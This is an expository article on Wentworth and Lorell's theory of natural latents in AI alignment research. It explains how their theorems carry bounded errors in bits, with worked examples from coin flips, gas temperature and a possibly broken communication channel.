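# Theorems that survive approximation: John Wentworth and David Lorell's standard and their work on natural latents

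## What natural latents are, and why exact theorems about them were not enough

A natural latent is a variable in a model of the world that accounts for everything separate parts of the world have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one of those parts alone. The temperature of a gas is the usual example. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), developed the theory with David Lorell, and the two have published on it since December 2023. They hold that a theorem meant for alignment should still give a useful conclusion when its assumptions are only nearly true.

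### Two agents with the same predictions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts with two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probabilities for the observables, X1 and X2, which might be measurements at two places or two times. But the models can contain different latents, which are variables that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain the observables, as a gambler might use a coin's bias to explain a run of heads. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

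If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the question is whether Bob's model contains anything that corresponds to Alice's concepts. The same question comes up between scientific theories, for instance when a physicist wants to know which concepts of the current theory will survive in its successor.

Wentworth and Lorell's answer rests on two conditions. *Mediation* holds when X1 and X2 are independent for anyone who knows the latent, L. For example, one roll of a die of unknown bias is evidence about the next only because it is evidence about the bias, so someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, since a good model ought to explain why its observables are correlated. *Redundancy* holds when an observer can work out L from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. The colour of a bicycle in a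 photograph is redundant because any small patch of the bicycle shows it.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an example when X1 and X2 are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because chaotic collisions have wiped out any other information one chunk might have carried about the other. A companion post from 2024, also called *Natural Latents*, gives a more everyday example, in which the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs.

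Alice's latent must satisfy redundancy to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1, or he could use X2 for the same reason. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition. The main theorem of the theory is that mediation and redundancy together are also sufficient for Alice's latent to be a function of any latent Bob may use.

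### Measuring errors in bits

Wentworth and Lorell measure how nearly a latent satisfies these conditions using quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x), is the average uncertainty about it. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, and I(X;Y|L) is the same reduction for someone who already knows L.

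The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a true distribution P and an approximation Q is Σ p log2(p/q). It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. The mediation error I(X1;X2|L) is a KL divergence where P is the actual joint distribution and Q is the nearest distribution in which X1 and X2 are independent given L. Wentworth and Lorell have used this measure from the start, though they later doubted that it is the right one.

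They have also used two versions of the definition, which they call stochastic and deterministic in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). Each version has three error terms, and a latent is natural to within ε if none of the three is larger than ε.

- Stochastic natural latent: I(X1;X2|L), I(L;X1|X2) and I(L;X2|X1).
- Deterministic natural latent: I(X1;X2|L), H(L|X1) and H(L|X2).

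The versions differ in how they treat noise inside the latent. I(L;X2|X1) is the information X2 adds about L once X1 is known, and it stays small even if L contains noise unrelated to the observables. If Alice adds the roll of an unrelated die to her latent, the temperature of the gas, the stochastic errors do not change, but H(L|X1) and H(L|X2) each rise by log2 6, about 2.6 bits. The deterministic version is stricter because I(L;X2|X1) never exceeds H(L|X1), so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger.

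Wentworth and Lorell call L approximately determined by X1 when H(L|X1) is small. In a footnote to their 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, they leave open whether this implies that some function of X1 equals L with high probability. It does. By a standard inequality, the best guess at L from X1 is wrong with probability at most half of H(L|X1), measured in bits. If H(L|X1) is 0.1 bits, for example, the guess is wrong at most one time in twenty.

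### The exact case

When every error is zero, a deterministic natural latent L is a function f1 of X1 and also a function f2 of X2, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. We can write the joint distribution as a table, with the values of X1 as rows and the values of X2 as columns, and group the rows and columns that give the same L. All the probability then falls into rectangular blocks, one for each value of L. Mediation also requires X1 and X2 to be independent within each block.

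| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The natural latent in this table is whether the numbers are low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Either observable is enough to tell which. Within each block, all four combinations are equally likely, so once the block is known, X1 is no further help in guessing X2.

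If each of the empty cells has even a tiny probability instead of zero, there is no longer an exact natural latent, even of the more permissive stochastic kind.

1. Suppose x1 and x2 can occur together. Exact redundancy means that someone who has seen both has the same beliefs about L as someone who has seen only x1, and also the same beliefs as someone who has seen only x2. So x1 alone and x2 alone lead to the same beliefs about L.
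2. If every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, this links all the values to one another, and all of them lead to the same beliefs about L. The observables therefore carry no information about L.
3. Exact mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent given L. But knowing an L that has nothing to do with the observables changes nothing about how they are related, so X1 and X2 must have been independent to begin with.

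A distribution with no zero probabilities thus has an exact natural latent only when the observables are independent and there is nothing to explain. Wentworth and Lorell point this out in *Natural Latents*, the December 2023 post that introduced the theory, where they call probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing". Exact theorems about natural latents do not strictly apply even to their standard example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Physics allows one chunk of the gas to be hot for a moment while another is cold, although this is very unlikely.

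### A bit copied with 1% noise

The smallest example of the problem has two observables with two values each. X1 is a fair coin flip, and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong 1% of the time. The two matching combinations have probability 0.495 each, and the two mismatched ones have probability 0.005 each. Every combination is possible and the observables are not independent, so no exact natural latent exists.

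Yet L = X1 very nearly is one. Someone who knows L knows X1, so the mediation error is zero, and so is H(L|X1). The only error comes from trying to recover L from the noisy copy. An observer who sees X2 is 99% sure of L, which leaves an uncertainty of

H(L|X2) = 0.01 × log2(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log2(1/0.99) ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.081 bits.

L is also natural to within 0.081 bits under the stochastic definition, since I(L;X1|X2) is 0.081 bits and the other two terms are zero. If Bob uses X2 as his latent, Alice's latent is a function of his to within the same 0.081 bits. Both errors fall to 0.011 bits with a flip chance of 0.1%, and to about 0.00002 bits with a flip chance of one in a million. The exact theorem applies only when the copy is perfect.

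Whether 0.081 bits is a small error depends on how much information the variables share. The noisy copy and the original share about 0.92 bits, so the latent captures nearly all of it. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand, share only about 0.082 bits. The bias mediates between them exactly, but it misses redundancy by about 0.20 bits, more than twice what the flips share. A constant explains nothing, yet it has a smaller error of 0.082 bits. Wentworth and Lorell use the two flips as their example of a case with no good natural latent, and they give the intuitive reason that one flip is far too little data to pin down the bias.

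### The standard

A theorem meets Wentworth and Lorell's standard if the error in its conclusion is at most g(ε1, ε2, ...), where ε1, ε2 and so on are the errors in its assumptions and g is a known formula that goes to zero as all the ε's go to zero. Each error is zero when the corresponding assumption or conclusion holds exactly. On its own, an exact theorem covers only the case in which every ε is zero.

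Wentworth and Lorell do not seem to state the standard in quite this form in any single text, so a reader has to piece it together from several. In the 2023 post *Natural Latents*, they write that the new framework handles approximation well, which was "a major piece missing previously". In the 2025 paper, they say they want all of their conditions to be robust to approximation, and in the abstract they describe this robustness as crucial for practical use. They also built their proof method around it. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, they set out a way of writing proofs in diagrams, and one "big benefit" they name is that such proofs extend automatically to the approximate case.

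The demand for a known rate is less explicit but matters just as much. Any latent with finite errors is natural to within *some* ε if ε can be as large as one likes. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered money for a proof about turning stochastic latents into deterministic ones. A commenter pointed out that some error, perhaps a much larger one, would always make the claim true, so the problem is only interesting if the new error is close to the old one. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured a "comparable" approximation. The shape of g matters a lot in practice. The bounds 2ε, √ε and 1/log2(1/ε) all go to zero as ε does, but when ε is 0.001 bits, they are 0.002, about 0.03 and about 0.1 bits respectively.

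### Earlier theorems without error bounds

Wentworth's work before 2023 had no such formula. He was looking for natural abstractions, his term for high-level summaries, like "tree" or "rotation speed", that many different minds would settle on. His best-known result was the Telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables where each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The states of ever larger shells of space around an object are an example. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he summarized the theorem as the claim that only information which is "arbitrarily perfectly conserved" on the way out stays relevant over a long distance.

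Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote out a formal proof of the theorem in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and then criticized its limited scope. The theorem covers the limit of infinite distance, and at any finite distance its constraints may not be deterministic. Most concepts that people care about apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away but is lost in noise at the distance of another galaxy, so it does not count as an abstraction in the infinite limit.

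The information the chain carries about its starting point can only decrease and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. For any ε, there is a point beyond which further losses stay below ε. But the proof gives no way to find that point, because a decreasing quantity can level off arbitrarily slowly.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a worse problem in a related theorem. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), he recounts finding that the theorem required infinitely many variables. He then constructed an example in which the mutual information in finite approximations did not converge to the mutual information in the infinite case, so even very large finite systems did not behave as the theorem describes. Soares wanted a theory of concepts like "window", and he called the shortcoming "fatal" because there are only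 finitely many windows, though he thought somebody could plausibly repair the theorem. He noted that physicists often use equations that work well in finite approximations and ignore complaints that the series blows up at infinity, whereas Wentworth was using a theorem that worked at infinity but could fail in finite approximations.

Wentworth largely conceded, agreeing with Jenner and colleagues that the results needed finite versions. He explained that he had kept his proofs as sketches partly because he did not yet know the best way to handle finite approximations. Replying to Soares, he wrote that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite approximations. The first natural latents post came out later the same year.

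### The case for the standard

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that the main reason to study ideal agents is that they are a limiting case which real agents approach. This defence of idealization works only if things near the limit behave nearly as they do at the limit. Centuries of experience show that this is true of friction, so engineers can reason about frictionless surfaces without an error term. The noisy bit is a warning that it may not be true of natural latents, because there the exact latent ceases to exist as soon as any noise is added. A theorem with an error bound is needed to show that what remains is still useful.

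In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Two chunks of gas are never perfectly independent given the temperature and pressure. A chunk also never determines the temperature perfectly. If the true temperature is very close to 50°C, two chunks may give different answers about whether the gas is above 50°C. Wentworth and Lorell therefore hedge twice when they write that the chunks "approximately all yield approximately the same temperature estimate".

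Finite data create a similar problem. Many rolls of a die determine its bias well but never perfectly. The 2023 post shows that replacing the bias with something exact, such as the observed frequency of each face, removes the leftover uncertainty but ruins the latent. Anyone who knows the exact frequencies and all but one of the rolls can deduce the missing roll, so the rolls are no longer independent given the latent. An estimate of the bias with a little randomness left in it avoids this problem. *Natural Latents* says that the most subtle mistakes in using the theory tend to come from this point. The latent works partly because it is imprecise, which is hard to accommodate in a theory that covers only the exact case.

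Wentworth's goals are also a reason to want theorems that hold approximately. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research strategy, he aimed for an understanding of abstraction good enough for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) that "works and generalizes robustly". In the 2025 update, he wrote that he expects to get feedback by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which he can't do if a theorem's assumptions fail in all of them. Talking about modularity in the 2022 interview, he also said that a wrong definition leads to theorems with overly restrictive preconditions and weak conclusions. By that test, a definition of natural latents that worked only for distributions full of exact zeros would look wrong.

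Bounds in bits can also, in principle, be connected to thermodynamics, because entropy and KL divergence are averages over a whole distribution, and the entropy of statistical mechanics is the same as information-theoretic entropy up to a constant factor. In the 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell tried to make one such connection by conjecturing that systems with natural latents follow maximum-entropy distributions, the family physicists use to describe a gas at equilibrium. The obvious tool for proving this is the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to have positive probability. But a distribution that meets this requirement has no exact natural latent unless the observables are independent. Wentworth and Lorell left the conjecture open.

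## Putting an error term into the conditions and carrying it through the proof

Wentworth and Lorell get their error bounds by writing every assumption of a theorem as a diagram with an error in bits. They then use only proof steps with a limit on how much error each can add.

### Diagrams as equations

The diagrams are Bayes nets, in which arrows run between variables without ever forming a loop. The variables with arrows into Y are the parents of Y. People normally use a Bayes net to define a probability distribution, but *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* takes the distribution as given and uses the net to state a property of it. A distribution P satisfies a diagram if

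P(Y1, ..., Yn) = ∏ P(Yi | parents of Yi).

The diagram X1 ← L → X2, for example, stands for the factorization P(L, X1, X2) = P(L) P(X1|L) P(X2|L), which is the mediation condition. An arrow allows dependence without requiring it, so three independent variables also satisfy this diagram.

The error of a diagram is the KL divergence between P and the product on the right. It is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per variable. If we list the variables so that every arrow points forward, the term for Yi is the information that the earlier variables add about Yi once its parents are known. In X1 ← L → X2, the only term that can be nonzero is I(X1;X2|L), the mediation error.

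"Y is a function of X" can also be written as a diagram, Y ← X → Y, with two copies of the same variable. The diagram means that someone who knows X learns nothing more about Y by looking at Y, which is true only if X determines Y. The two copies always agree, so the true probability of any outcome is P(x) P(y|x). If the copies were independent given X, as the diagram requires, the probability would be P(x) P(y|x) P(y|x). The true probability divided by the diagram's is 1/P(y|x), so the error is the average of log2(1/P(y|x)), which is H(Y|X).

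For the bit copied with 1% noise, the diagram X1 ← X2 → X1 represents two separate guesses at X1 based on X2. The guesses disagree about 2% of the time, while two copies of the real X1 always match. The diagram's error is the 0.081 bits found earlier.

### Four rules and their costs

The *Frankenstein rule* combines diagrams over the same variables. If some ordering of the variables makes all arrows point forward in both diagrams, we can build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either one. The new diagram's error is at most ε1 + ε2, because each of its error terms appears in one of the originals. Adding up only the terms used gives a tighter bound.

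Without the ordering condition, we could "prove" that any two variables are independent. Every pair of variables satisfies both A → B and B → A, so we could take A from the first diagram and B from the second, and neither would have a parent in the combined diagram.

Under *factorization transfer*, if a distribution Q satisfies a diagram exactly and D_KL(P||Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the same diagram to within ε. Suppose Q models a series of die rolls as fair and independent, while the real rolls, distributed according to P, are slightly biased and slightly correlated. The divergence from P to Q reflects both the bias and the correlation. P's error on the independence diagram is calculated using P's own probabilities for each roll, so it reflects only the correlation.

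Under the *bookkeeping rule*, if every distribution that exactly satisfies diagram G1 also exactly satisfies G2, then the error of G2 is at most the error of G1. Anything that follows from a single diagram in the exact case therefore adds no error in the approximate case. The proof applies factorization transfer to the distribution that G1 implies. *Some Rules* originally listed several separate bookkeeping rules, one of which, about reordering variables within a fully connected group, does not hold in general. Wentworth and Lorell added the single rule in October 2024 to cover all the valid cases.

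The *dangly bit lemma* comes from the July 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. If X determines Y to within ε, and a diagram containing X holds to within ε′, then we can add a copy of Y as a child of X, and the larger diagram holds to within ε + ε′. The extra error is I(Y;Z|X), where Z is the other variables. It can't exceed H(Y|X), because Z can't provide more information about Y than the uncertainty that remains once X is known.

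### Mediator Determines Redund

The main theorem takes its name from "redund", Wentworth and Lorell's word for a latent that satisfies redundancy. Let L be any mediator between X1 and X2, and let L′ be any redund. Then

H(L′|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + H(L′|X1) + H(L′|X2).

If the three errors on the right are small, L nearly determines L′. Wentworth and Lorell picture L as a pipe between X1 and X2, so information present at both ends must have gone through it. Their proof by diagrams has four steps.

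1. Start with X1 ← L → X2, which has error I(X1;X2|L).
2. Hang a copy of L′ from X1, which adds at most H(L′|X1).
3. Hang another copy from X2, which adds at most H(L′|X2). The diagram is now L′ ← X1 ← L → X2 → L′.
4. Drop X1 and X2. Ignoring variables never increases a KL divergence, and what remains is L′ ← L → L′, whose error is H(L′|L).

The same bound follows from a few lines of information theory.

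1. H(L′|L) = I(L′;X1|L) + H(L′|L,X1). This splits the uncertainty about L′ into the part that X1 removes and the part that it leaves.
2. H(L′|L,X1) ≤ H(L′|X1), since knowing L as well can only help.
3. I(L′;X1|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + I(L′;X1|L,X2). The right-hand side is the information that X2 and L′ together give about X1, which is at least what L′ gives alone.
4. I(L′;X1|L,X2) ≤ H(L′|X2), for the same reason as in the dangly bit lemma.

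Substituting the last three lines into the first gives the theorem. The algebra is quicker to check, but the diagrams make it easier to see which assumption each term comes from. The diagram rules also work for proofs with more variables, where the algebra gets harder to follow.

The bound can be exact, as in the noisy bit example with L = X2 and L′ = X1. The mediation error and H(L′|X1) are then both zero, so the theorem's inequality reduces to H(X1|X2) ≤ H(X1|X2).

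### Why the first version was more complicated

The December 2023 version of the theorem in *Natural Latents* used the stochastic definition. L can't determine any noise in L′, so the theorem could show only that L′ provides no information about the observables beyond what L provides. Even this required a third assumption, that the two latents are related only through the observables.

To see why, suppose Bob's latent includes a coin flip unrelated to anything else, and Alice's latent records whether that flip matches some bit of X1. Alice's latent alone gives no information about X1 or X2, so it passes the stochastic redundancy test. But the two latents together determine the bit of X1, which Bob's latent alone may not reveal. Wentworth and Lorell fixed this by resampling, which replaces Alice's latent with a fresh random draw given the observables. This removes any link to Bob's latent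 that doesn't go through the observables.

The deterministic definition rules out the example because H(L′|X1) is a full bit. The July 2024 post assumes determinism, which gives a shorter proof and better bounds but loses the resampling construction. The March 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, which still used stochastic latents, has a bound of 2(ε1 + ε2 + ε3) for two observables, with one ε for each of the three assumptions. The deterministic bound counts the mediation error once instead of twice and doesn't need the third assumption.

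Wentworth and Lorell later called the March 2025 paper "mediocre". In the post accompanying its replacement, they blamed the stochastic definition, which had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything. They had kept it because they worried that deterministic latents might be less general, then an open question.

### Corollaries and a converse

Suppose N is a deterministic natural latent whose errors are all at most ε. N is a redund, so the theorem applies to N and any other mediator M. If M's mediation error is also at most ε, then H(N|M) ≤ 3ε. N is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains nearly all the information in N.

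N is also a mediator, so the theorem gives H(R|N) ≤ 3ε for any redund R with errors at most ε, which makes N the largest redund. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other to within 3ε. For example, if all the errors are 0.01 bits, Alice's natural latent leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about Bob's.

Alice also needs redundancy in the approximate case. If she wants a guarantee that H(L|M) ≤ δ for every exact mediator M that Bob might use, the guarantee must cover M = X1 and M = X2, which gives the redundancy conditions with error δ. Conversely, redundancy errors of ε guarantee that H(L|M) ≤ 2ε for every exact mediator M, so the necessary and sufficient conditions match to within a factor of two.

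The converse relies on Bob being free to use all of X1 as his latent. If he could store only a small summary, Alice might get her guarantee from a less redundant latent. *Natural Latents* (September 2025) therefore claims that its conditions are the most general only "absent further constraints". Both directions also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables.

### Two batches of coin flips

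The paper works through one numerical example, in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2, the bias is L, and the median of the first batch is L′.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(L′|X1) is zero too. The second batch usually has the same median, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that H(L′|X2) is 0.058 bits.

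They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens with probability 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is about 1 bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

If we use one redundancy error for both batches, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that the bound drops to 0.058 bits if we track the two errors separately, since one of them is zero. The true value of H(L′|L) is about 0.041 bits, so the second bound is about 40% too high, while the first is nearly three times the true value.

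### Many observables

Errors add at every step, so a proof that combines many diagrams can end with a useless bound. For n observables, the 2023 post and the March 2025 paper use a weaker redundancy condition, in which an observer can work out the latent from all the observables except any one. The proof builds a diagram for each omitted observable and joins the n diagrams with the Frankenstein rule. The bound grows in proportion to n, which the 2023 post calls "somewhat unimpressive".

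The September 2025 paper requires each observable to determine the latent by itself. Under this condition the bound need not grow with the number of observables, because we can pick any two and ignore the rest. But a single roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, so the condition fails for individual rolls. For 1,000 rolls, the paper goes back to the weaker condition, notes that the bound is poor, and recommends treating the first 500 rolls and the second 500 as two observables.

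Grouping variables can greatly reduce the total error, as a coin example shows. Let the latent be whether at least 500 of 1,000 flips are heads, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Leaving out one flip matters only if exactly 499 of the others are heads. This happens one time in 1,000 and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the error is 0.001 bits per flip. The errors for all 1,000 flips add up to 1 bit, which is all the information in the latent, so the bound is uninformative. If we split the flips into two halves, each half leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and the total is 0.08 bits.

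However, grouping does not help with every latent. For the exact bias of the coin, the stochastic redundancy errors add up to about 0.7 bits if we leave out one flip at a time and about 1 bit if we use halves. More flips do not help either, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The information that the two halves share grows from about 3.4 bits with 500 flips in each half to about 8.4 bits with 500,000, so the error shrinks relative to the shared information, but the error in bits does not go to zero.

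### Too many digits

Coin flips never determine the bias exactly, so the deterministic definition requires a rounded bias. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly say that rolls determine a die's bias "to reasonable precision". How much to round is a compromise. The table gives approximate errors, in bits, for four latents calculated from 1,000 coin flips, with the two halves of 500 flips as the observables.

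| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error for each half |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.4 | 0 |
| Whether at least half the flips are heads | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Proportion of heads, in ten equal bands | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Exact number of heads | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The first three rows show the trade-off. A finer latent explains more of what the halves share, but it is harder to work out from one half. The exact number of heads does badly on both measures, and its mediation error is even larger than that of a constant. If there are 523 heads in total, the first digit is informative about the bias. The last digit gives almost no information about the bias, but it helps fix the total of the two halves, which creates a new dependence between them.

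A random draw from the likely values of the bias avoids the problem because the randomness wipes out the information in the low-order digits, as a reply in the comments on *Natural Latents* explains.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* puts the compromise into formulas. Let S = I(X1;L) + I(X2;L). For a latent that is a function of the observables,

- mediation error = I(X1;X2) + H(L) − S
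- sum of the two redundancy errors = 2H(L) − S.

Among latents L with the same entropy H(L), the one with the largest S has the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. A computer search for natural latents could therefore maximize S at each level of entropy, which is probably easier than minimizing the errors directly. The level of entropy then sets the balance between the mediation and redundancy conditions.

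### Evidence of practical use

In the 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" the problem of approximation in his earlier mathematics. The next job was to close the gap between theory and practice, ultimately by building a product and getting feedback from its users.

Readers of LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth and Lorell post their work, have so far been more impressed by the mathematics than by its uses. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists the first natural latents post 16th in the forum's annual review. One reviewer thought the post deserved to be remembered as a classic, but also wrote that Wentworth and Lorell "seem to have run into difficulties building useful applications". Another found the idea helpful for judging how detailed a conversation should be, but had not got much value from it and thought they could probably have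 learned the same thing from ordinary Bayes nets.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure mediation and redundancy errors in a real data set or a trained AI model. The errors are much easier to calculate for the coin, because its probabilities are known exactly. With a neural network, a researcher would have to estimate entropies from samples of variables with thousands of dimensions. They would also have to decide what X1 and X2 are, and the first reviewer complained that Wentworth's posts do not make clear how to pick these out from a general stream of data.

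## Testing the assumption that two agents predict the same things

The main theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to give exactly the same probabilities for the observables. In its abstract, *Natural Latents* claims robustness only to "approximation error in the natural latent conditions". Real agents never make exactly the same predictions, and a person's may differ greatly from an AI system's.

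Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that if two agents' predictive distributions are within ε of each other in KL divergence, the agents' natural latents carry the same information about the observables, to within some multiple of ε. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, they presented a counterexample.

### A channel that may be broken

A communication channel takes in a string of a million random bits, X1, and outputs another million-bit string, X2. Either the channel works and X2 is a perfect copy of X1, or it is broken and X2 is unrelated noise. Alice is almost sure it works, and Bob is almost sure it is broken. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^-50, about one in 10^15.

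1. Alice expects the strings to match. Bob gives any particular matching pair about 2^-50 times the probability that Alice gives it, so the KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is about log2(2^50) = 50 bits. The divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits, because Alice gives the mismatched pairs 2^-50 times Bob's probability.
2. X1 is a natural latent for Alice. It mediates exactly, and X2 fails to reveal it only if the channel is broken. The error is about 2^-50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2^-30 bits, or a billionth of a bit.
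3. A constant is a natural latent for Bob. Anyone can work out a constant, so redundancy is exact. The mediation error is the mutual information between X1 and X2 under Bob's distribution, which is again about 2^-30 bits.
4. Alice's latent carries a million bits of information about the observables, and Bob's carries none.

The gap between the latents is 20,000 times the divergence between the distributions. Choosing different natural latents does not help, as we can see from an identity in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026. For any latent L and any distribution,

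I(L;X1,X2) = I(X1;X2) + I(L;X1|X2) + I(L;X2|X1) − I(X1;X2|L).

The last three terms are the stochastic errors. If none is larger than ε, the amount of information L carries about the observables is within 2ε of the amount they share with each other. The observables share a million bits under Alice's distribution and almost nothing under Bob's, so Alice's natural latent must carry about a million bits more information about them than Bob's does.

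### What the example rules out

With N-bit strings and a mixing weight of 2^-n, the divergences are about n bits, the naturality errors are about N/2^n bits, and the latents differ by N bits. (The post gives the general divergence as 2^-n, but this must be a slip, since its own calculation gives n.) If we hold the errors at ε by setting N = ε × 2^n, the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence. This rules out any bound that is polynomial in the divergence, including a proportional one.

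In this form, the example covers only large divergences, because the errors are small only if n is well above log2 N. For strings of 1,000 bits and errors of 0.01 bits, the divergence is about 17 bits. This form of the example therefore does not rule out a bound for agents who differ by a small fraction of a bit.

That hope fails when the agents give different weights to the channel working. Suppose both agents think the million-bit channel is almost certainly broken, but Alice gives it a 1 in 4,096 chance of working while Bob still gives it 2^-50. The divergences are now about 0.009 and 0.0004 bits. Bob's constant latent is as good as before. Alice can use a "match latent", which equals the shared string if X1 and X2 are the same and "no match" otherwise. Its errors are about 0.003 bits, yet it carries about 244 bits of information on average, because there is a 1 in 4,096 chance that it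 contains a million bits. Longer strings can make the difference in information between the two latents as large as we like while the divergences and errors go to zero.

The match latent is also natural for both agents in the original example, with errors of about 2^-44 bits, so Alice and Bob could share a single latent there. They would still disagree about how much information it is likely to contain.

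### Another measure of distance

The simplest fix is to stop calling Alice's and Bob's distributions close. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the two distributions are intuitively very different, and that a KL divergence that looks small may not mean much. But they are reluctant to give up KL divergence because they want bounds that hold for a whole system and connect to thermodynamics.

Total variation distance, t, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the original example it is almost 1, its maximum, because Alice is nearly certain of a match and Bob is nearly certain of a mismatch. We can use this measure to prove a version of the translation theorem that tolerates disagreement.

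1. Suppose Alice's latent has redundancy errors of at most ε bits. Her best guesses at it from X1 and from X2 are each wrong with probability at most ε/2, so the two guesses differ with probability at most ε.
2. Under Bob's distribution, they differ with probability at most ε + t.
3. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the two guesses are independent given his latent. Two independent guesses cannot agree more often than one of them takes its most likely value.
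4. Bob can therefore predict Alice's guess from his own latent, and he is wrong with probability at most ε + t.

If Bob's mediation error is δ bits instead of zero, the probability rises by at most 0.59√δ. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by KL divergence. The same inequality gives t ≤ 0.59√D, where D is the KL divergence in either direction. A divergence of 0.01 bits keeps t below 0.06, but at 50 bits the inequality is useless.

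This result limits how often a translation fails, but Wentworth and Lorell want a limit on how many bits it loses. In the example with unequal weights, Bob's constant latent leads him to guess "no match" every time. By Alice's probabilities, he is wrong once in 4,096 cases, but each failure loses a million bits. A bound on the probability of failure leaves out the size of that loss, which a bound in bits has to include.

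### A latent built by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell's second idea is to require agents to use a particular natural latent. To build it, an agent draws a new value for each observable from its distribution given all the others, and takes the list of new values as the latent. If the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of a die, the agent estimates the bias from the second and third batches and generates 500 new rolls to replace the first, then does the same for the other two. The new rolls keep what the batches have in common and replace everything else with new noise.

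Wentworth and Lorell showed earlier that, for three or more observables, if some stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, the resampled latent has errors of at most 16ε. Their proof did not cover two observables. In a test on normally distributed variables, the resampled latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, slightly less than the 2.139 bits for the variable they had used to generate the data.

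In the channel example, Alice's resampled latent almost always contains the string, and Bob's is almost always noise. The amount of information still differs by about a million bits, as it must. But Wentworth and Lorell calculate that what a given value of the latent implies about the observables differs by only about 100 bits on average.

In July 2024, they added a general bound to the post. It compares the two agents' rules for drawing the latent from the same observed values. For k observables, the average KL divergence between the rules is at most k times the divergence between the predictive distributions. The proof is short:

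1. The fresh values are independent given the observed ones, so the divergence between the rules is a sum with one term for each observable.
2. By the chain rule, the divergence between the full distributions is one of these terms plus the divergence on the remaining observables. Neither part is negative, so no term exceeds the full divergence.
3. There are k terms.

The bound goes to zero as the divergence does, so it meets Wentworth and Lorell's standard for this conclusion. They call it "mediocre" because of the factor k, and suspect they can improve it a lot. They can't improve it for two observables, since the channel example reaches the full 2 × 50 = 100 bits. They also can't improve it for arbitrary distributions over more observables. For example, if any k − 1 of k coin flips are fair and independent, and the agents disagree only about whether the total number of heads is even, then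 each term equals the full divergence.

The divergence may be much smaller for distributions with a good natural latent. If the channel had a second output that also copied the input when the channel worked, any two of the three strings would show whether it was working. Alice and Bob would then resample the third in almost the same way, and the divergence between their rules would be close to zero instead of the 150 bits the bound allows.

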